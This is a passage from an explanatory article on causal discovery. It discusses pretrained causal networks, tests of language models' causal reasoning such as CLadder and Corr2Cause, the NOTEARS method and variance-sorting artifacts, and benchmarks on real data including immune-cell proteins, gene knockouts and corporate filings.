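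These scores don't show that observational data alone are enough. Most rows in CauScale's simulated training data come from an intervention on one variable, and the network's input identifies that variable. With ten variables, only about one row in eleven is purely observational. Peng and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes. When Blöbaum and colleagues ran CauScale on their benchmarks without any information about interventions, its F1 was 0.37. F1 and average precision aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the near-perfect result depended on the type of data.

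A pretrained network can also handle just one step of causal discovery. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) uses one only to estimate how well each candidate graph predicts the data, and leaves the search to an established method with a supporting proof. The paper notes that networks that perform the whole task are still poorly understood in theory.

### Networks that estimate effects

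Other networks estimate the effect of a treatment without producing a graph. During training, the simulator generates a passive dataset from a random causal model, then intervenes in the same model to find the true effect. The network must predict this effect from the passive data alone.

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) compares three such networks. CausalPFN was trained only on models in which the data include every confounder. Do-PFN was also trained on models with hidden confounders, so that it could learn to report more uncertainty when the data don't determine the effect. CausalFM consists of separate networks for different sets of assumptions, including the kind researchers relied on when they used sickle-cell trait to estimate the effect of malaria.

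The CausalPFN paper proves that the network's estimate approaches the true effect as a dataset grows if and only if the models in its simulator make the effect identifiable, meaning that no two of them fit the same passive data but imply different effects. A real dataset with an important hidden confounder is therefore unlike anything in CausalPFN's training data, and nothing in that training would lead the network to report extra uncertainty.

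Stith and colleagues tested the networks on two datasets based on a well-known study of job training. The people's characteristics are real, but a computer program generates their outcomes, so the true effects are known. The table compares the networks with two standard methods. The T-learner fits one model to treated people and another to untreated people. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people who were unlikely, given their characteristics, to be treated or untreated as they were.

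| Method | Error in average effect, 16,177 people | Error in average effect, 2,675 people |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% |

CausalPFN did about as well as the standard methods on the larger dataset and worse on the smaller one. The other two networks estimated effects close to zero. Stith and colleagues stress that CausalPFN took about 18 seconds and the T-learner half an hour, but nearly all of that half hour was tuning, because the researchers allowed 15 minutes for each of the T-learner's two models. The test also contains no hidden confounding, so it doesn't show how well the networks would handle it.

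The tutorial describes several attempts to deal with these weaknesses. One study found that some of the networks are biased because their simulators mostly generate weak confounding. One network accepts partial knowledge of the graph, such as that one variable comes before another, and another reports a range when the data can't determine an effect exactly.

Someone who already knows which confounders to adjust for can use a pretrained network just for the curve fitting. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* with TabPFN, a network pretrained to make ordinary predictions from tables. TabPFN estimated each person's chance of treatment and expected outcome, and a standard formula combined these into an estimate of the treatment's effect.

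In simulations with complicated confounding, estimates based on TabPFN and similar networks were off by less than 10 per cent on average, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect about 90 per cent of the time. The best conventional alternative was off by 15 per cent, and its intervals contained the true effect 66 per cent of the time. In samples of 200 people, TabPFN could fail badly by memorising who had received the treatment, unless the researchers made each person's predictions without using that person's data. The study is unfinished and has not been peer reviewed. The necessary confounders were available in all its simulations, so its results show only how accurate the estimates are when that condition is met.

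### What text can teach

A language model learns which words tend to follow others by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Some of that text reports the results of interventions, such as the experiments that infected volunteers with malaria. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning about causes from other people's experiments, so this training doesn't necessarily limit the model to the first of Pearl's three levels.

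The quality of the text limits what the model can learn this way. Until the late nineteenth century, many doctors believed that foul air from marshes caused malaria, whose name comes from the Italian for "bad air". A language model trained only on the medical books of that time would probably repeat this mistake. The patient records in those books might contain evidence against the theory, but learning to predict sentences would not necessarily lead the model to find it.

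In 2023, *Causal Parrots*, by Matej Zečević and colleagues, argued that language models can produce statements about causes without being causal themselves. For example, a scientist can study the effect of altitude on temperature by taking measurements on a mountain, while a language model is trained on sentences about it, such as those in an encyclopedia. The paper suggests that this text is produced by a kind of higher-level causal model, whose variables are themselves facts about causes. Altitude affects temperature, so people write that it does, and the language model learns to associate questions about altitude and temperature with that answer. On this view, the language model has learned a correlation between statements about causes, and it will fail when it has no such statement to repeat.

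This is a plausible account of how a model answers familiar questions, and it explains why right answers to them are weak evidence of reasoning. But it doesn't show that repeating is all a language model can do. In an episode of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast with Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma, who tested GPT-4 on causal tasks, one speaker recalls changing his mind after theoretical work showed that transformers can in principle represent any computer program. A program for causal reasoning could therefore be among the things they learn, but experiments are needed to find out whether training actually produces one.

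### Learning to experiment by imitation

In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a program could learn how to find causes by watching, without acting during its training. The program saw records of an expert who intervened on the variables in a small artificial world, observed the results, and then used them to reach a goal. The researchers trained it only to imitate the expert's next move.

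The researchers then let the program act in worlds with causal links that had never appeared in the records. It ran experiments, discovered the new links and used them. It had passively learned a strategy for discovering causal links, but it learned about these particular links from its own interventions. The researchers also found that a language model could apply such a strategy to a new case after reading a few examples, provided the examples included explanations.

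A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. Human text contains many accounts of people who had some information, made a decision and saw the result. A model that imitates such text could pick up ways of making decisions as well as facts. Another view in the discussion is that Pearl would probably still insist that no amount of such text would help without a built-in ability to represent causal models. Lampinen's results count somewhat against that view, because his team trained its program by imitation, without giving it a causal graph. But his artificial worlds were small, and the expert's experiments were well chosen.

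### Pearl's later remarks

Pearl has changed his position on what current AI systems can do. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), Dana Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, reminded him of their claim that AI programs worked only on the first level. Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that text may contain information from the two higher levels. According to *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, a written summary of another conversation, he also said, with reservations, that language models can learn from the causal models embedded in what people write.

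The theorem still holds, but Pearl now accepts that it doesn't apply to language models in the way he had applied it to earlier systems, because language models' training data include more than observed frequencies. Wu and Yu go further in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, arguing that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, although they still see value in giving machines explicit causal models. "Refuted" is right for the broad claim that all machine learning is stuck on the first level, but too strong for the narrower claim in Pearl's 2018 paper, which was about systems that learn only associations.

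### Recalling, reasoning and inferring

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from treating three abilities as one:

| Ability | Example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known cause | Does malaria cause fever? | Text the model has read |
| Reasoning from a stated graph | If P causes Q and nothing else links them, would removing Q change P? | The question and the rules of causal reasoning |
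| Inferring structure from new data | Which of these three unnamed columns is an effect of the other two? | The data and some assumptions |

The early result that attracted most attention came in 2023, when Kıcıman, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of the variables in the Tübingen pairs, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which was the cause. It answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time, far more often than the methods that use the measurements. This tested recall, since GPT-4 saw no measurements. It had also read about the collection during its training, and could reproduce about 60 per cent of the missing entries in a table describing the pairs. The result shows that a language model is a convenient source of expert opinion on which of two variables is likely to be the cause, but it isn't evidence that the model can discover a causal link no expert knows about.

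CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, measures reasoning from a stated causal graph. Each of its roughly 10,000 questions describes a small world, including which variables affect which and some probabilities, and requires a yes-or-no answer about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. Some of the worlds contradict common sense and others use made-up words, so remembering facts about the real world doesn't help. GPT-4 answered 62 per cent correctly, and 70 per cent when its instructions led it through the formal steps. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The made-up words made little difference, which suggests that the model could do more than repeat causal facts, although its reasoning was not very reliable.

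Corr2Cause, another 2023 test by Jin and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether models can infer causal structure. A typical question states that A is correlated with C, B is correlated with C, and A and B are independent, then asks whether a given causal claim must be true. The same pattern identifies fever as an effect of both malaria and influenza in the village survey. GPT-4's F1 score was 29 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random answers. Smaller models that the researchers trained on thousands of these questions scored up to about 95 per cent, but did much worse when the wording or letters changed, apparently because they had learned features of the wording instead of the rules.

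Models trained to reason at length before answering have done better. In 2025, Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar reported large gains on Corr2Cause with OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R models. The same year, Wentao Sun and colleagues raised the F1 of Qwen3-32B, a smaller reasoning model, from 33 to 48 per cent by having it first write out a graph of the stated relationships. These scores probably understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do. The rules of the PC algorithm also solve the puzzles mechanically, so a language model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to work through them in words.

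Corr2Cause still doesn't test inference from data, because each question states which variables are independent. With a real table, someone has to work out the independences from a limited number of noisy rows. In one test on real measurements, described in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded twelve signals from a car's internal network, hid the names of six, and had programs based on language models name those six. One program labelled the car's acceleration along the road "pitch rate", the speed at which the car tips forwards or backwards, and gave another signal the same name. A second program called the acceleration "front left wheel speed", and used that name for three other signals too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the names depended mainly on which signals the language models associated with cars, and little on the measurements.

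In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an ordinary causal discovery algorithm first finds a graph from the measurements without using any names. In this graph, the unnamed signal lies between vertical acceleration and pitch rate. The system uses such relationships to narrow down what the signal could mean, and a language model then puts the result into words, in this case correctly. With half the names hidden, the system did 2.2 times as well on the car data as the best competing method. They suggest that the graph may be free of the biases in human knowledge, but the algorithm relies on assumptions that people chose.

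A similar test would show whether a language model had used the data in the village survey of malaria, influenza and fever. The tester would swap the labels on the influenza and fever columns before giving the model the table, so that "malaria" and "fever" were independent and both were associated with "influenza". A model that relied on the data would identify "influenza" as the common effect or report that the labels look wrong, whereas one that relied on memory would still give malaria and influenza as causes of fever.

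The same test wouldn't work with the Burkina Faso records, because a table of only malaria and fever fits an arrow in either direction. If a language model looks at that table and says that malaria causes fever, it is right, but it must have learned that from text. If the columns were called X and Y, the best answer would be that the table doesn't show which way the arrow points.

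## How well causal discovery works on real data

To test a causal discovery method, researchers compare its graph with the true one, but for most real data nobody knows the true graph. They therefore simulate data from a graph they choose, use systems they can experiment on, or ask experts which causes are real. Several methods that did very well on simulated data have done much worse on real data.

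### Scoring a graph

Suppose the true graph is the one from the village survey:

exposure → malaria → fever ← influenza, with fever → clinic visit.

*Precision* is the share of a method's arrows that are in the true graph, and *recall* is the share of the true graph's arrows that the method found. The *structural Hamming distance* is the number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to turn the method's graph into the true graph.

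Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proposed the *structural intervention distance*, which counts a graph's wrong predictions instead of its wrong arrows. To predict the effect of X on Y, a researcher adjusts for the variables that the graph shows as direct causes of X. If the graph shows Y as one of those causes, the predicted effect is zero. The distance is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which this method gives a wrong answer. Five variables form 20 ordered pairs.

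| Method's output | Precision | Recall | Structural Hamming distance | Structural intervention distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arrow reversed (fever → malaria) | 75% | 75% | 1 | 5 |
| All the true arrows plus four extra ones | 50% | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| No arrows | – | 0% | 4 | 8 |

The first graph needs only one correction, but anyone who used it would wrongly conclude that curing malaria has no effect on fever, and would get four other effects wrong. The second graph adds arrows from exposure to fever and from exposure, malaria and influenza to clinic visits. Half of its arrows are wrong, and by structural Hamming distance it is no better than a graph with no arrows. It still predicts every intervention correctly, because adjusting for these additional earlier variables does no harm if there is enough data.

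### NOTEARS

Older search methods such as GES change one arrow at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way to adjust all the arrows at once. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows form no loops.) Their method, NOTEARS, keeps a table W with a number for the strength of every possible arrow. It looks for the strengths that best predict each variable from the others by a weighted sum, with a penalty for large strengths when data are scarce. Without a further condition, every variable would help to predict every other, and the graph would be full of loops. The condition is

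h(W) = trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables. W ∘ W is the table with every entry squared, so that positive and negative strengths can't cancel. Multiplying this table by itself k times gives, on its diagonal, the total strength of all routes that return to their starting point in k steps. The exponential adds up the results for every k, giving less weight to longer routes, and the trace sums the diagonal. If there are no loops, all that remains is the number d, and h is zero.

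With two variables and an arrow of strength 1 in each direction, h is 1.09. Weakening one arrow to 0.5 lowers h to 0.26, weakening it to 0.1 lowers h to 0.01, and removing it makes h zero. Because h changes smoothly, a standard optimisation program can gradually remove the loops while it improves the predictions. Zheng and colleagues wrote the whole method in about 50 lines of code.

The researchers tested NOTEARS on random graphs with 10 to 100 variables. It was more accurate than a fast version of GES, especially when the graph had many arrows. They left PC and LiNGAM out of the reported results because both had done much worse than NOTEARS and GES. Many other researchers then built on the NOTEARS formula, for example by replacing its weighted sums with neural networks.

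### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that much of this success came from how researchers simulated their data. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. Reisach and colleagues gave each arrow a random weight, positive or negative, with a size between 0.5 and 2. In their simulated graphs, on average, more than 94 per cent of the routes from a cause to a direct or indirect effect led from a smaller variance to a larger one. The figure would be about 50 per cent if variance were unrelated to causal order.

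NOTEARS benefits from this pattern because it minimises the total squared error. Suppose parasite load has variance 1 and temperature equals load plus noise, also with variance 1, so temperature has variance 2. Whichever way the arrow points, the total error is the variance of the supposed cause plus the part of the effect's variance that the supposed cause can't predict.

| Units | Error with load → temperature | Error with temperature → load | Arrow with the smaller error |
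|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Load → temperature |
| Load in units a tenth the size | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | Temperature → load |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |

Changing the units of one variable reverses the arrow, although nothing about the patients has changed.

To test how well variance alone would work, Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple method that sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops the weak predictors. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and a similar method called GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse, and the simple method did no better than choosing a random order. PC, GES and a later version of LiNGAM don't depend on the scale of the data.

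Sorting by variance also worked for curved relationships. In one set of simulations, drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable with a larger variance gave an average structural intervention distance of 7.6, compared with 59.5 for a random order. The improvement was at least comparable to some researchers reported for much more complicated methods.

Using variance is a problem only when the units are arbitrary. In the Burkina Faso study, parasite counts ranged from a few to many thousands per microlitre, while temperatures differed by a few degrees. Sorting these measurements from lowest to highest variance would therefore put temperature first and identify it as the cause of the parasites. Giving the counts in millions per microlitre would reverse the order.

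### What has changed in benchmarks

Many researchers now rescale simulated data before testing a method, but this doesn't remove every trace of the causal order. In a chain of variables where every arrow has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the correlation between neighbouring variables rises along the chain, from 0.71 for the first pair to 0.82 for the second and 0.87 for the third. Rescaling leaves these correlations unchanged, so someone who knows how the simulator works can guess which end of the chain came first, even though independence tests can't distinguish the two directions. Reisach and colleagues recommended reporting how well a simple sorting method does on every benchmark.

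The ranking of methods can change with the measure used to compare them. On Blöbaum and colleagues' 14 real and partly simulated datasets, NOTEARS had a lower F1 score than PC (0.31 compared with 0.45) and did about as well as a naive method based only on correlations (0.30). By structural Hamming distance, however, NOTEARS did better than PC, with 1.19 corrections per variable compared with 1.31.

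Newer benchmarks include more real systems. Jonnalagedda and colleagues list industrial processes and river networks, where the direction of flow is known. When a pretrained network is tested on simulated data, the simulator can resemble the one that generated the network's training data. Blöbaum and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, CausalArena, that identifies this overlap as a central difficulty.

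### Proteins in immune cells

The most widely used real dataset comes from a 2005 study in *Science* by Karen Sachs and colleagues. They measured 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells, under nine conditions. In some conditions, they added chemicals that activate or block particular molecules, so the data include interventions. Biologists had studied these molecules for decades, so the researchers could compare their results with a graph based on earlier work. The graph their method produced had 17 arrows, all with some support in earlier publications, but lacked three well-established ones.

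Later methods have often done worse. Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS and a fast version of GES on 7,466 of these cells, using a reference graph with 20 arrows. NOTEARS produced 16 arrows and fast GES produced 17. Both graphs had a structural Hamming distance of 22 from the reference, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

This comparison was difficult for both methods because they treated the 7,466 cells, which came from all nine conditions, as a single sample. An unrecorded intervention can create correlations that no graph of the 11 molecules explains. The data also lack the pattern of growing variance. Reisach and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the routes in the reference graph ended at a molecule with a larger variance than the one where they began, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. No method they compared, including NOTEARS, did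 best both before and after rescaling.

The reference graph may be wrong too. Researchers use several versions, some with 17 arrows and others with 20. Biologists established many of the arrows in other types of cell or under other conditions, and some of those connections may be inactive in this experiment. The graph has no loops, although cells use feedback to control their signals. Joris Mooij and Tom Heskes reported evidence of feedback in these data in 2013. The graph has only 11 variables and about 20 arrows, so errors in it could easily explain a difference of one or two corrections between methods.

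### Switching off genes

Experiments can replace the reference graph. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, researchers can suppress A and see whether B's activity changes. *CausalBench* (2022), by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses more than 400,000 measurements of single cells in which biologists had suppressed particular genes. It scores a method by how strongly the supposed effects change when their supposed causes are suppressed, and by how often a pair of genes that the method left unconnected turns out to be connected.

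Methods based on causal theory did no better than others. Methods that used the records of interventions did no better than those that used only observations, even though interventions should make the problem much easier and do so in simulations. This was partly because many methods could not handle so many genes. According to a later version of the study, published in 2025, a public competition produced several methods that did better.

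These scores are based on total effects, but an arrow represents a direct effect. If gene A affects gene C only through gene B, suppressing A still changes C, so a method can lose points for correctly drawing no arrow from A to C. This makes it hard to judge a graph's accuracy from the scores alone, but it doesn't explain why methods with more information did no better.

### Machines with known wiring

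Another way to get a reliable reference graph is to build the system. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, describe two computer-controlled devices. One is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and the other is the light tunnel on which every method for finding hidden variables in photographs failed. A computer can set a fan's speed or a lamp's brightness at random, record every sensor and repeat this thousands of times with little effort. The researchers worked out a causal graph for each device from its design and checked it with experiments.

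The noise, sensor errors and shapes of the relationships are real, so a method can't succeed by exploiting artifacts of simulation. But the devices are much simpler than a cell or a village. Their builders know all the important parts, and the data don't depend on which patients came to a clinic. A method that fails on the chambers even when the data meet its assumptions is unlikely to be reliable in medicine, but one that succeeds may still fail there. The light tunnel is now one of Blöbaum and colleagues' 14 datasets.

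### What companies do and what happens to their accounts

Most data that people want to analyse are messier. Jonnalagedda and colleagues built a benchmark, CauFin, from the public filings of 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters from 2018 to 2025. It records 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt, completing an acquisition or replacing a director, and 11 items from the companies' accounts, such as revenue and current assets. The task is to identify which actions directly affect which items.

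Without seeing the data, three annotators judged whether each action directly affects each item. They counted an effect as direct if it doesn't pass through any other recorded variable. For example, issuing shares brings in money and so raises equity. After a financial expert helped settle disagreements, 222 pairs were direct, 429 were not and 130 were uncertain. Excluding the uncertain pairs left 651 for scoring.

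The main score is an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. It compares each direct effect of an action only with items that the same action doesn't directly affect. The researchers tried different ways of preparing the data, and different settings for some methods, and kept whichever agreed best with the experts' labels, so the scores are higher than a user without labels could expect.

| Method | Score within each action | Gain over shifted dates | Score within each item |
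|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ (independence tests) | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Granger causality | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS (curved relationships) | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (neural network) | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS (NOTEARS over time) | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
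| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |

Cross-correlation is the simplest method in the table. For each company, it measures how strongly an action correlates with an item one to four quarters later, then averages the results across companies. None of the six discovery methods performed nearly as well.

However, a score of 0.824 doesn't mean that cross-correlation is good at finding causes. Some items are much more often direct effects than others. Of the 66 scored pairs that involve other comprehensive income, an item that includes gains and losses from exchange rates, only two are direct, so a method that always ranks these pairs low will nearly always be right about them. Ranking each pair by how many other actions directly affect the same item, without looking at any company's accounts, scores 0.860, higher than every method in the table.

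The last two columns are meant to remove this advantage. For the "gain over shifted dates", the researchers moved every action to a different time in the same company's history, at least five quarters away, and ran each method again. This breaks the link between an action and what followed it but keeps everything else about the companies and items the same. Cross-correlation still scored 0.587 on the shifted data, so a little over a quarter of its advantage over guessing did not depend on when the actions happened. LiNGAM scored 0.643 on the shifted data and 0.700 on the real dates, so most of its advantage over guessing did not depend on timing either.

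The last column compares different actions' effects on the same item, so knowing which items are usually affected no longer helps. Cross-correlation still scores highest, at 0.643, but its margin of error overlaps with that of Granger causality, at 0.579. This comparison is too strict in one respect, because it also removes real effects that many actions share. On either measure, cross-correlation gave some information about which effects are direct, and the discovery methods gave no more.

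### Why the methods struggled

Jonnalagedda and colleagues then measured several properties of the data that could explain these results, starting with extreme values. Even after they trimmed the most extreme figures, 1 per cent of the records accounted for between 27 and 76 per cent of the total squared variation, depending on the item. A method that minimises squared error is therefore heavily influenced by fewer than a thousand unusual records out of almost 90,000.

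The accounts also change slowly. Five of the 11 items, including revenue, were close to random walks, in which each quarter's value is the previous one plus a random change, so successive records from the same company add little new information about them. Depending on the item, the 89,931 records contained only about as much information as 3,600 to 58,000 independent ones.

Many actions are also rare. The researchers added artificial effects to the real data and found that an action had to occur about 750 times before a simple test could reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Forty of the 71 actions occurred less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct effects. The test detected 31 per cent of the direct effects of the rarest quarter of actions and 80 per cent of those of the most common quarter. A typical action also fell in the same financial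 quarter as another action by the same company 89 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the accounts.

More frequent actions would not have solved every problem. Discovery methods normally have to work out which variables to hold fixed, but Jonnalagedda and colleagues took these from the experts' graph for items that measure activity over a quarter, such as income and cash flow. If the graph were complete and the tests reliable, associations without a direct effect should have disappeared. Instead, 64 to 83 per cent of those the test had detected remained, and in one version the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533. The graph may be missing some causes, hidden factors such as a company's plans may affect both its actions and its accounts, or the tests may not have captured the real relationships.

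A relative of FCI designed for data over time attributed almost every association it kept to a hidden common cause. In the main runs, it identified none of the 222 direct effects as causal. The researchers had limited it to holding two variables fixed at once to save computing time, and they think this limit explains the result better than hidden causes do. They had to limit PCMCI+ in a similar way. Allowing more variables changed little for either method, but neither ever ran without restrictions.

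The experts' labels are uncertain as well. All three annotators agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs without a direct effect, but on only 95 of the 222 direct ones. They judged whether an accounting mechanism exists, not how large its effect is, so a pair can count as direct even if the effect is too small to matter. Nobody has confirmed the labels by experiment, since companies don't issue shares at random. But labelling errors alone probably don't explain the results. A simple comparison of companies that took an action with those that didn't scored 0.658 on all 651 pairs and 0.647 on the pairs where the annotators were unanimous.

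CauFin includes only companies that existed throughout the period, and a different method might do better, so it doesn't show that causal discovery is impossible with such data. But a user could have checked the data for extreme values, slow change and rare actions before running any of these methods, and the results would have been good reason to distrust the methods' graphs.

### Predictions that experiments confirmed

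Causal discovery has made some correct predictions, mostly in cell biology. Sachs and colleagues learned a network with an arrow from the protein Erk to the protein Akt, a connection that earlier work supported much less than most of the others. When they reduced the amount of Erk in cells, Akt became less active, while a third protein, PKA, didn't change significantly. The network had predicted both results. This is good evidence for one arrow, but the method had learned from data that already included interventions on other molecules. Without those interventions, it recovered far fewer of the known connections.

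In 2010, Marloes Maathuis and colleagues used a version of PC to predict which yeast genes affect which others from observations alone, using 63 measurements of ordinary yeast. Because PC cannot always determine which way an arrow points, their method calculates an effect for each graph that fits the data and uses the smallest one to rank the genes. They compared the ranking with 234 experiments in which biologists had deleted a single gene. The predictions of the strongest effects were right much more often than those from standard regression methods, though many were still wrong.

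In 2012, Daniel Stekhoven and colleagues tested a refined version of this method with new experiments. They ranked the genes of thale cress, a small plant, by their predicted effect on flowering time, then grew plants in which some of the top-ranked genes were disabled. Almost half of the tested mutants flowered at a significantly different time. The strength of this evidence depends on how many randomly chosen mutants would have done the same. The ranking had also placed several known flowering genes near the top, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

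Invariant causal prediction has had a similar success. Peters and colleagues applied it to a larger yeast dataset with almost 1,500 gene deletions, holding some back for testing. The method reported only eight effects among millions of possible gene pairs, and the held-back experiments confirmed six. A method that rarely reports an effect can therefore be fairly reliable when it does.

Each of these studies tested whether changing one gene or protein changed something else, so none confirmed a whole graph or established that an effect was direct. Researchers are also more likely to publish predictions that succeed, and nobody has counted the failures. The results are good evidence that causal discovery can help biologists choose which experiments to do first. They are much weaker evidence for relying on a discovered graph without a follow-up experiment, as a health ministry would if it changed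 its malaria policy because of a graph learned from clinic records.
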